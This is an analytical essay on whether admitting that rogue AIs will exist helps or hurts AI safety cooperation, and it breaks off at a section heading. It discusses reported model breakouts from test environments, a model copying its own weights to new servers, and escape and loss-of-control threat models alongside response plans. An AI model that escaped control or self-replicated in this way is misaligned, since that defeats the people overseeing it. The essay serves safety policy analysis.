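# Does publicly conceding that rogue AIs will exist help or harm cooperation on AI safety?

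## What the concession says, and who makes it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the intentions of those responsible for it. Most AI safety work aims to prevent such systems, but some researchers and officials now say publicly that some rogue AIs will exist despite this work. Critics fear that this statement, called "the concession" here, will weaken cooperation on safety. Its defenders reply that people don't prepare for a danger until someone acknowledges it.

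People of both temperaments spoke in August 2026 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Weeks earlier OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked into other systems. CNN's Matt Egan, in *Godfather of AI*, quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton telling a press conference there that smarter systems would have "more and more ability to escape control". On a panel at the same event Hinton forecast "lots of nasty cyberattacks", but stressed how uncertain the future is. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who runs the startup World Labs, was on that panel and objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering", though she found "total utopian talk" no more helpful. Her complaint was about tone, and the panel was not quite a debate about the concession. Kenneth Washington, in *AI 4 Keynote Recap*, recalls a session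 mostly about jobs, with Andrew Ng as the third speaker.

Hinton's own position is also narrower than it sounds. He told reporters that people would not keep control of such systems "in the simple way of just outthinking them". He then said that developers should make AI care about people, and might manage it "because we're still in control". So he had given up on containment, which means keeping an AI system within the computers, networks and permissions assigned to it, but not on prevention as a whole, which also includes alignment research, slower development and other work that makes rogue AIs fewer or less likely. Readers who saw only CNN's headline, which was about bracing for more rogue AIs, would have missed his proposed remedy.

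### The vocabulary

The counterpart of prevention is preparedness: work that reduces the harm once a rogue AI exists, such as detection, response plans and sturdier infrastructure.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives the example of an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted the training but differed from the one its trainers intended. Such an agent is misaligned but harmless, and it becomes rogue only if it also escapes its operators' control.

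The same experts define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which is sensible because a recovery plan is of little use when recovery is impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers on the subject often don't explain what control is.

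Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" already counts as loss of control. Under that definition, loss of control had happened several times by the summer of 2026, but under the International AI Safety Report's definition it almost certainly had not happened at all. Stix and colleagues worry that such loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over lesser events, and that the public will then dismiss the whole danger as speculation. If they are right, a vague concession that rogue AIs will exist does damage that a precise one would not.

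### Three claims in one sentence

"Rogue AIs will exist" can express at least three claims:

- Some AI systems will act outside their permissions (the breach claim).
- Some will get away from the people who run them and keep going despite efforts to shut them down (the escape claim).
- Humanity will lose control for good (the permanent-loss claim).

The disclosures of July 2026 show that the breach claim is no longer a forecast, but the escape claim still is. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, found that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks that guard rented cloud computers. In one laboratory study, though, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This evidence is old for the field and does not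 support a confident prediction about 2027 in either direction. Experts cited in the same report disagree about permanent loss. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

Stix and colleagues reach a similar ranking by a different route. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, and sorted them into "Deviation", "Bounded" loss of control and "Strict" loss of control. These categories only roughly match the three claims. Deviation stops at the economic damage that US agencies treat as a national-level event, so a sufficiently expensive breach would count as Bounded loss of control. Strict loss of control means extinction, whereas people could lose control permanently and survive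 in bad conditions. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which grades the problem on a scale that reaches Level 5, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to come on gradually, so the boundaries may also blur in practice.

A person can consistently accept the breach claim and reject the other two. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) largely takes this position. It grants that the "rogue" incidents were unsettling, but attributes them to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix, and denies that there is any expert consensus on extinction scenarios. There is indeed no such consensus, but that isn't evidence that the scenarios are unlikely. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, took a related view. According to 董's Chinese round-up *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI Really Destroy Humanity?"), Gomez blamed the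 breakouts on weak container security rather than any inner drive towards autonomy, though he also called these models the most powerful cyberweapons ever made.

Hinton treats breaches as fact and expects AIs to become better able to escape. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and that he thinks nobody knows how to estimate it.

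An AI's escape would not necessarily mean a permanent loss of control. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* allows for the possibility that one rogue system gets loose and people, or other AI systems, defeat it. Bengio and colleagues also describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens, without any system escaping.

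### How strongly, and with what plan

A speaker can present any of these claims as possible, likely or certain, and people who read it secondhand often get a stronger version than the speaker gave.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He presented permanent loss of control only as a possibility.

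Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, make the most carefully argued case for "likely". They think AI capabilities will probably keep growing, and that economic and strategic pressure will push companies and governments to use these systems in high-stakes settings, with wider access and broader permissions. Unless someone manages those pressures, society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have everything they need to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a simple malfunction, which might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. They therefore conclude that society is "highly unlikely" to avoid ever facing a loss-of-control threat. Their reasoning is theoretical, and they decline to put numbers on the risk. They also think that governance and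 technical controls could indefinitely prevent the vulnerable state from leading to loss of control.

Claims of certainty appear mostly in headlines. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), from a partisan opinion site, relays reporting by the news outlet Axios, but the passages it quotes are milder than its title. Many industry insiders told Axios that they believe a major event will occur within six to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The attacker in those passages could be a criminal using a good model rather than a rogue AI.

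Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sounds more certain than any of these people, but he does not concede that rogue AIs will exist. He claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. His colleague Aaron Scher made a similar conditional claim in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He said that "if humanity builds" such a system with current methods, it would go "catastrophically wrong". Both are arguing for the most drastic form of prevention, which is not building the system at all, so grouping them with people who say "rogue AIs are coming anyway" reverses their position.

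Concessions also differ in whether the speaker offers a plan. In a 2023 talk, Hinton wished for a simple solution he could push and said, "I'm not sure there is a solution." Bengio and colleagues write that safeguards "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", and in the next sentence turn to measures that help society absorb the shock. Their statement is the nearest thing to an official concession, since nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the text, although the report endorses no policy. But "AI-related incidents" includes fraud and misuse as well as rogue systems. On loss of control, the same experts say only that managing it could require substantial preparation in advance.

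The difference in form matters because it can leave a listener with fatalism or efficacy. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is fixed, so effort makes no difference. Efficacy is the belief that an available action works and that one can carry it out. Saying only "it will happen" encourages fatalism, or at least does nothing to counter it. Adding "and here is what limits the damage" gives listeners a basis for efficacy. But a plan also risks what economists call moral hazard, in which people take less care to prevent a harm because its consequences have become easier to bear.

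### Bengio's argument of 2023

The modern form of the idea owes much to Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. In 2023 Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, set out the reasoning as a short chain of hypotheses and claims. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle match human intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would then pull ahead, because it can copy itself and pool what the copies learn. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. It follows that somebody could build a superintelligent system with goals of its own, and unless those goals firmly included human well-being, it would be what he calls a potentially rogue AI: an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. (His definition sets the bar far above a mere breach.)

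Bengio claims only that someone *could* build such a system, but he gives reasons why someone may. Once the way to build one is public, a single person who has the skills and wants mass death is enough. Companies and armies also compete by giving their systems more autonomy. Even if researchers solve alignment and know how to build safe superintelligence, he writes, "it is not clear how to prevent potentially rogue AIs from also being built".

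When many projects each run a small risk of producing a rogue AI, the claim that rogue AIs "could" exist gets closer to the claim that they "will". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 independent projects each run a 2 per cent risk. The chance of at least one rogue AI is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Halving the risk at every project only lowers that chance to about 63 per cent, but it cuts the expected number of rogue AIs from two to one. Someone can therefore be nearly sure that *some* will exist without expecting any particular project to fail or thinking that care is pointless.

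An AI that a malicious builder releases on purpose fits the ordinary definition of a rogue AI poorly, because it is doing what the builder wants. It counts as rogue only if "those responsible" includes the people who made the underlying model and did not want this. Bengio counts it as rogue, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats deliberate human release as a route to loss of control.

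The point was unusual at the time, even among people who worried about AI. In the thread *Yoshua Bengio how rogue AIs may arise* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called it "rarely discussed" and "in want of a champion".

In September 2023, Bengio argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that good regulation could greatly reduce the danger but was unlikely to be foolproof. Some countries would have weak rules or none, firms and armies would cut corners under competition, and criminals and terrorists would ignore the rules. The rules themselves would come late or contain mistakes. "Beyond regulation, humanity needs a Plan B," he wrote, and he proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, with mostly public funding, that would develop safe defensive AI systems to counter rogue ones. If one laboratory's system went rogue, it would face several others of at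 least equal ability.

The case for a plan B does not depend on conceding that rogue AIs are certain to exist. Bengio, in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, asks whether humanity should have one "even if this were a low-probability event". His argument rests on the high stakes. A speaker can argue for preparedness by saying only that rogue AIs are possible, which raises the question of what anyone gains by saying they are certain.

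The two 2023 texts also describe different kinds of cooperation. In the blog post, the shared danger gives rivals such as the US, China and Russia a motive to agree on a treaty, much as fear of nuclear war led Washington and Moscow to negotiate. In the article, democracies work together on defences and keep their methods secret so that neither a bad actor nor a rogue AI can study them. The two programmes may be compatible, but a non-democratic government could understandably see the second as a threat.

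### Four levels of cooperation

Cooperation on AI safety happens at four levels: public support for policy, researchers' work, agreements among companies, and agreements among states. The same concession may help cooperation at one level and harm it at another.

Voters who hear that a serious incident is coming may demand rules. Researchers who hear it may move from alignment to incident response, which is a gain only if an additional researcher is more useful there. According to Axios passages quoted by PJ Media, company executives know that regulation "has no chance of passing right now" but still want to shape the laws that Washington will turn to "after a first catastrophic event". The expectation of a disaster has given these rivals a reason to think about rules for afterwards, but it is much less clear whether it has given them any reason to hold back beforehand.

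Conceding that rogue AIs will exist can both help and harm cooperation between states. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio names two conditions for a treaty to succeed: a common interest, and a way to verify that the parties comply. The concession strengthens the common interest, since a rogue system "would not respect any border". But one of the main grounds for expecting rogue AIs is that software is easy to alter and hide, which also makes compliance hard to verify. Anyone who accepts the concession on those grounds therefore has a reason to doubt that the treaty will hold. Bengio replies that controls built into advanced chips might supply the verification, as one layer among several.

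The concession is often accompanied by the claim that if Silicon Valley does not build the most powerful systems first, someone else will, probably China. Mint's *AI race*, a newspaper column, rejects this claim as "inevitability rhetoric". The claim is a prediction about rivals, not about rogue AI, but a listener could easily hear one as support for the other.

### Who asks whether saying it helps

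Hardly anyone seems to have written about whether the concession itself helps or harms cooperation, and no one appears to have tested it on an audience. The available evidence concerns similar messages and older dangers, and applies only in part.

Bengio comes closest to a direct statement. In TRT World's 2023 report *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*, he calls himself "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but worries that simply saying "We're doomed" is not going to help. He published his Plan B months later, so he must have objected to admitting failure without proposing what to do next, rather than to the admission itself. He has since replied to people who think regulation is useless because the genie is out of the bottle. He grants that it is "possibly" out, but says "we still have individual and collective agency" and that merely lowering the probability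 of a catastrophe would be a win.

Other critics object to alarm in general. The sceptics TVW describes say that doomsday talk distracts from present harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest firms. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained in 2023 that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* holds that the debate has "overshadowed the necessary and careful parsing of the risk itself", but agrees that governments and developers have real risks to deal with. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

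These critics fear that alarm motivates people but misdirects their effort. The worry about resignation is that alarm leaves people too discouraged to act at all. Both could be true of different audiences, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Li's term "doomerism" covers both worries without distinguishing them.

Among the defenders, Hinton answered at Ai4 that "unless we worry about it now, there could be problems", and that companies with money in AI have an interest in telling the public that it won't go rogue. People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because the subject sucks "all the air out of the room". He answers that nobody tells climate campaigners to stop discussing long-term effects because it might hurt the discussion of short-term adaptation, and that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want public oversight.

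The post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* raises the sharpest version of the doubt, which concerns rivals. If a rogue system may be hiding somewhere, must everyone keep racing to build stronger AI systems indefinitely to be ready for it, or "are we allowed to exercise restraint at some point?"

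## Whether expecting failure weakens the case for prevention

We can ignore rivals for now and consider a single decision-maker, such as a government that controls all AI development in its territory and bears all the harm from it. For that government, the value of prevention is how much it reduces the chance of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rogue AI would do 100 units of harm and that prevention cuts the chance of one from 0.6 to 0.3. Prevention is then worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 units. Now suppose the government has monitoring, backup systems and an emergency plan that would halve the harm. The same cut in the chance is then worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 units. Prevention that costs 10 units is still worthwhile, but prevention that costs 20 no longer is.

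If the preparations themselves cost 5, the government's expected total (the remaining harm plus whatever it spends) comes out like this:

| What the government buys | Total if prevention costs 10 | Total if prevention costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Prevention only | 40 | 50 |
| Preparedness only | 35 | 35 |
| Both | 30 | 40 |

The critics are right that preparedness can weaken the case for prevention through moral hazard. But for a government that bears all the harm itself, dropping the expensive prevention is the better choice because it lowers the total from 40 to 35.

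Conceding that rogue AIs will exist, by contrast, changes only what people believe about the chances, not the harm any of them would do. A listener who believed the figures above might become more pessimistic and put the chance at 0.9 without prevention and 0.6 with it. Prevention is then worth exactly what it was, and preparing as well is worth twice as much. If she thinks prevention still halves the chance, from 0.9 to 0.45, its value rises to 45, or 22.5 once the preparations are in place, and even the version that costs 20 is worth its cost again. Prevention becomes worthless only if she thinks the chance is 0.9 whatever anyone does. "Some rogue AIs will exist" doesn't imply that kind of fatalism, though people may well hear it that way.

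### Who pays when prevention fails

The economics paper *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes "self-protection", spending that makes a loss less likely, from "self-insurance", spending that makes it less severe. These correspond to prevention and preparedness. It also shows that market insurance, where somebody else pays part of the loss, need not make people careless.

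A fair insurer charges p/(1 − p) for each unit of net payout, where p is the chance of the loss. The price is 1.50 when the chance is 0.6 and about 0.43 when it is 0.3, so customers can get cheaper cover by taking more precautions if the insurer can see them. If the insurer can't see them, customers get no discount for care, and being insured means they lose less if the loss occurs. Self-protection will therefore "usually be discouraged by market insurance", according to a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist.

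AI developers could easily end up like the second customer. If a government pays for emergency teams and clean-up, and developers pay nothing that depends on how careful they are, the preparations give the companies free insurance. The sensible remedy is to make carelessness expensive, for instance through liability, rather than leave the public unprepared. It takes experiments to find out how strongly people react to this kind of protection.

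In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) extended the model from individuals to countries. In the later version, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, they report that countries tend to misallocate spending between self-insurance and self-protection, and that there is a moral hazard problem within the bureaucracies that manage this spending.

Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that the market values properly, but not irreplaceable ones. This limit of the model matters here because if people lose control of AI permanently, they can't reduce the damage afterwards. Preparations that halve the harm from an escape may do almost nothing about a permanent loss of control, and prevention keeps its full value of 30 against that outcome. People who concede that some AIs will escape, but who worry most about losing control permanently,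 therefore have little reason in this model to want less prevention.

### Nearly certain and still worth reducing

The example so far has one rogue AI that either appears or doesn't. With many AI projects, as in the earlier example of 100, it can be nearly certain that at least one rogue AI will appear, even though care still reduces how many do. If we assign an amount of harm to each escape, we can estimate how much harm that care prevents.

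Suppose the world should expect 10 escapes in a decade without further effort and 4 with it, and that each escape does 10 units of harm. The effort then prevents 6 expected escapes and 60 units of expected harm. If escapes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. That chance is about 99.995 per cent without the effort (λ = 10) and about 98.2 per cent with it (λ = 4). Someone who asks only whether rogue AIs will exist sees a change of less than two percentage points and may wrongly conclude that the effort was wasted.

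Preventing some escapes can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if others still happen, as long as each escape is unlikely to be catastrophic. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of leading to permanent loss of control. Cutting the expected number of escapes over a decade from 10 to 4 then lowers the chance of a permanent loss from about 9.5 per cent to about 3.9 per cent, although it remains nearly certain that some rogue AIs will exist. If every escape were fatal, the same cut would barely reduce the risk, and only effort that pushed the expected number well below one would be worth much. Anyone who argues that the count doesn't matter because one escape might end everything therefore needs to estimate how often escapes end in catastrophe, which can't be inferred from the concession that rogue AIs will exist.

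Escapes may also be correlated. If a single flaw in a widely used model caused most of them, an expected number of 10 could mean a one-in-ten chance of 100 escapes and otherwise none. A rogue AI would then be unlikely to exist, despite the high average.

Reducing escapes from 10 a decade to 4 also lengthens the average wait for the first one from one year to two and a half. Three philosophers have argued that this extra time could make things worse, though most people would count it as a further benefit.

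### The climber who is bound to fall

In *AI Safety* (2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety measures can work the same way, because a measure that delays the failure of an increasingly powerful system also ensures that the system can do more damage when it fails.

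Their argument has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur.
- The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be.
- With the safety measure, AI will on average be more powerful at its first failure than without it.
- If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

If all four premises hold, the safety measure is a mistake. The argument does not apply to every kind of safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, one of the paper's examples, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time. The paper also presents the argument partly as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion and the reader has to decide which premise to reject.

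The first premise is a much stronger claim than the concession that rogue AIs will exist. Cappelen and colleagues define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, although they think other definitions would work too. An AI could act outside its permissions, or escape its operators for a month, without killing anyone. Someone can therefore expect many rogue AIs without accepting the premise.

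The third premise depends on the kind of prevention. Suppose that AI gains 10 points of power a year and that a disaster strikes every two years on average. The first disaster then comes, on average, at 20 points. Safety work that halves the rate of disasters raises this to 40, as the argument requires. Halving the speed of development instead lowers it to 10, so the first disaster comes while AI is weaker. Doing both leaves it at 20. A commenter on LessWrong's thread about *AI Safety* made this objection, saying that the paper overlooks pausing or halting development, the central measure that safety advocates want. Another commenter accepted the paper's criticism for his own alignment methods. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view, so their argument against "AI safety" is closer to the strictest form of prevention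 than its title suggests.

Optimists might reject the first premise and hold that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because it delays them, and later disasters are worse. Safety would have to become almost perfect, and they see three obstacles. First, every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices. Second, the last bit of precision is the hardest to achieve, while destruction needs none. Third, even if AI helps with safety, so that protection keeps pace with danger on average, protection will still fall behind at some point, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

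These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will achieve perfect safety, but weaker reasons to think that delay is bad, because that also requires the damage to keep growing. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that could kill her. Above that height, a fall would be no worse, so extra chalk only gives her more time alive. They answer that AI might do something worse than kill everyone. That may be true, but their argument then depends on a much more exotic fear than the one it started from.

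The objection that seems most damaging concerns what happens after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, because that attack is now on the town, but cuts total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village, but add that the answer could change if its destruction might lead people to protect the town. If losing the village cut the chance of both later attacks by just half a percentage point, the expected number of deaths would be about the same either way.

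So a great deal depends on whether small early disasters prevent large later ones. A climber who falls from four feet stops climbing, but an industry may carry on after a disaster unless it learns from it. Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about that kind of learning. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue against critics who hope to learn from failure, saying that fallible institutions apply lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. If that is true, an early disaster does little to prevent a later one, and letting it happen just adds to the harm. They can't easily claim both that institutions learn too slowly and that early disasters prevent later ones. People can also learn from failures that kill nobody, which good monitoring would reveal and which no one has to deliberately allow.

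In August 2026 a forum writer applied similar reasoning to public messaging. He argued that disasters are inevitable and early ones will be milder, so people should talk less about better containment and delayed releases and more about transparency and misalignment. He still thought it immoral to call for weaker controls.

Assuming failure can also be a way of thinking about prevention. An engineer can assume that a bridge has collapsed and look for the cause without being resigned to the collapse. In a follow-up paper, *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. They start by assuming that AI will destroy humanity and then ask what could stop that. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, finds this reversed order refreshing and thinks it separates the possible rescues more clearly. One of those rescues is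 successful alignment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne remain doubtful about it in their reply to critics, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones.

Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary preparedness measures, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI is about to release. They doubt, though, that anyone could soften a truly catastrophic failure, because undoing damage takes more precision than causing it. They also suggest that mitigation may spread out the timing of failures, which raises the expected damage if later failures are increasingly destructive. If damage equals the square of the year, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average. The arithmetic is correct, but they don't explain why a measure such as a food reserve would change when an AI fails. Their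 more plausible worry is that AI that seems safe attracts money, which speeds up dangerous development.

Cappelen and colleagues also allow that climbing "could be a great idea" if the climber has handles fixed to the rock instead of chalk. The handles make a fall less likely, and she can grab them on the way down. This concession matters for what governments should do.

### Plans for an AI that has got loose

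People who write response plans for loss of control argue for candour on practical grounds, since it is hard to settle who would shut down what without first admitting that a shutdown might be necessary. Many of the measures they propose are ways for people to intervene in AI systems.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND Corporation study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and companies lacked a shared framework for recognising the danger. Companies' safety frameworks were inconsistent on escalation, and there was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Some of the study's recommendations concern preparedness, such as training exercises and measures for halting an incident quickly. Others concern prevention, asking developers and researchers to prioritise alignment and validated safety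 cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and governments to strengthen the protection of model weights. Early detection serves both purposes. The Institute for Security and Technology also argues for watching for warning signs, so that people can step in before a failure of control does visible harm. If most of the spending went on measures like these, the trade-off in the table above would largely disappear.

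Other RAND researchers tested what happens without a plan. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour exercise four times, each with a different group. In all, 50 people played senior US security officials, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The players first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

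Players in the exercise wanted a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and felt that the United States had neither done the planning nor built the capabilities. Their response also depended heavily on whom they blamed. An attack by China would have been an act of war, while a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China, and they couldn't prepare for both at once. This is perhaps the best argument for including rogue AI in official plans, because a government that has never considered it may spend the first week accusing a rival. The exercise can't show whether such planning draws effort away from prevention, since its scenario assumed that prevention would fail.

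Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research still give priority to prevention, even though they call it "implausible" that society will never face a loss-of-control outcome. They write that the outcomes are "not yet set in stone" and rank staying out of the vulnerable state as the most robust thing to do today. To do this, they propose limiting where advanced systems operate, what they can affect and what they have permission to do. If society becomes vulnerable anyway, they want it to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, technical controls and emergency plans that officials can easily carry out.

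They jump from the claim that nobody can prove an AI system will never malfunction to the conclusion that, as a precaution, one should assume it eventually will. They compare each deployment to a roll of the dice. Even if a bad roll is bound to come some day, prevention changes how often it comes, and once in ten million rolls is far better than once in ten.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported that the British government lacked the legal powers it would need to step in during an AI emergency, and that existing safeguards depended largely on AI companies' voluntary promises. The lawyer Whittaker describes these findings in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In 2026 the centre published a study of gaps in how the UK government handles the risk of losing control of AI, and a framework that names the conditions for such a loss: misalignment, corrigibility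 (whether a system lets people correct it) and empowerment. A government could act on those conditions before an AI system escapes.

### Recovery that is costly and recovery that is impossible

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University published the most ambitious plan, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, in May 2026. He first asks whether people could regain control at all.

Where recovery would be "extremely costly", he wants a response plan. The authorities would halt the incident by restricting the infrastructure that AI systems run on, remove the threat before switching it back on, and then rebuild. Accidents would trigger automatic circuit breakers like those that stop trading when a stock market falls. Against a hostile system, the authorities would deliberately escalate their response, seeking higher political authorisation for each step.

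Where recovery would be "impossible", all the work has to happen beforehand. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list such scenarios and then change infrastructure until recovery from each one is possible, even if extremely costly. For example, large power plants would keep a physical shutdown mechanism that can't be bypassed over a network. He calls this work resilience. It doesn't fit neatly under preparedness because, although it assumes that an AI has already got loose, its purpose is to prevent permanent loss of control.

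Gruetzemacher also wants resilience against the emergency measures themselves. The most drastic, shutting down power and production, would probably disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, and leaders would understandably hesitate to order it. Suppose a president sees a 10 per cent chance that an incident will do 1,000 units of harm unless she orders a shutdown. The shutdown would prevent an expected 100 units of harm. If it would itself do 150 units, she should refuse, but if reserves of food and medicine reduce that to 50, she should give the order. His claim that preparation makes leaders more willing to authorise emergency measures is therefore sound reasoning, though he has no observations of real leaders to support it. The same reserves also make false alarms more likely to end in a shutdown, because the president would now act when the likelihood of harm is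 just over 5 per cent, rather than just over 15. Gruetzemacher recognises this problem and would generally not use automatic triggers for the most drastic measures.

His political claim is weaker. He calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable", in contrast to proposals for slowing AI development. This is believable for circuit breakers, which stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have, but much less so for rebuilding the controls of power grids and robots around the world. By his own account no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and it is unclear which organisation could manage the larger programme. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts over three rounds in early 2025 about 11 categories of measures. The experts were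 not very optimistic about feasibility, which is some reason to be cautious about any claim of political ease. The study is old by now and did not compare resilience with a pause, so it can't show which is politically easier.

Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI system from trying to seize control by making success look less likely. Deterrence could work only on a system that weighs its chances, and he accepts that it would not prevent accidents. His scheme does not cover how to detect an incident or how countries would coordinate, and he lists both omissions among its main limitations.

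### Whether the plans need an announcement

A government could do much of this without saying anything about rogue AI. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the country prepares for the consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, "regardless of their cause". The players in the RAND exercises similarly looked for steps they wouldn't regret whoever was behind the attack, and settled on measures such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

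The British government has also considered loss of control, with little publicity. In February, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. The public-facing National Risk Register treats AI more broadly as a "chronic" risk. A week later, another minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), answered a question about preparations across government in a reply also titled *Artificial Intelligence*. He said that "many experts" take the possibility of loss of control seriously, and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute, a government body.

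China has been more open about the possibility of AI emergencies, though not about the details. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents as possible emergencies alongside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). People don't generally read such a list as a prediction that prevention will fail, just as they don't take a fire drill to mean that a fire is expected.

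Some parts of a plan can't be kept quiet, however. If the British government lacks the powers to intervene, it needs a law, and it will have to tell Parliament what the law is for. Compulsory incident reporting and shutdown arrangements that involve hundreds of private companies can't be kept quiet either. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* also raises the question of who would speak to the public when false messages flood people's feeds. In two of the four RAND exercises, the players discussed the public's reaction, and early in the crisis they mainly wanted to avoid panic. People seem unlikely to stay calmer if they first hear of the possibility of a rogue AI during the emergency.

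For all these purposes, it is enough to say that prevention *could* fail. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, takes its approach from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts routinely prepare for threats whose nature and timing they don't know. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, treats the uncertainty as a reason to raise policymakers' awareness and speed up the response. A British security speech quoted by the House of Lords Library rejected "Hollywood movie scenarios" but said it "would be reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. The UK Government (2026) comes closer to a concession in its report on national resilience, which accepts that "no government can prevent every crisis" and then turns immediately to preparing for them, but it is referring to crises in general.

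A stronger statement than "a rogue AI is possible" can change the size of the budget. If a rogue AI would cause 100 units of harm and preparations would halve that, preparing is worth 45 units when the chance of a rogue AI is 0.9, but only 0.5 when the chance is 0.01. Both chances count as "possible", so an official who privately believes the chance is 0.9 but publicly says only that a rogue AI is possible may persuade the treasury to fund only what a chance of 0.01 would justify.

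## How the concession changes the choices of rivals

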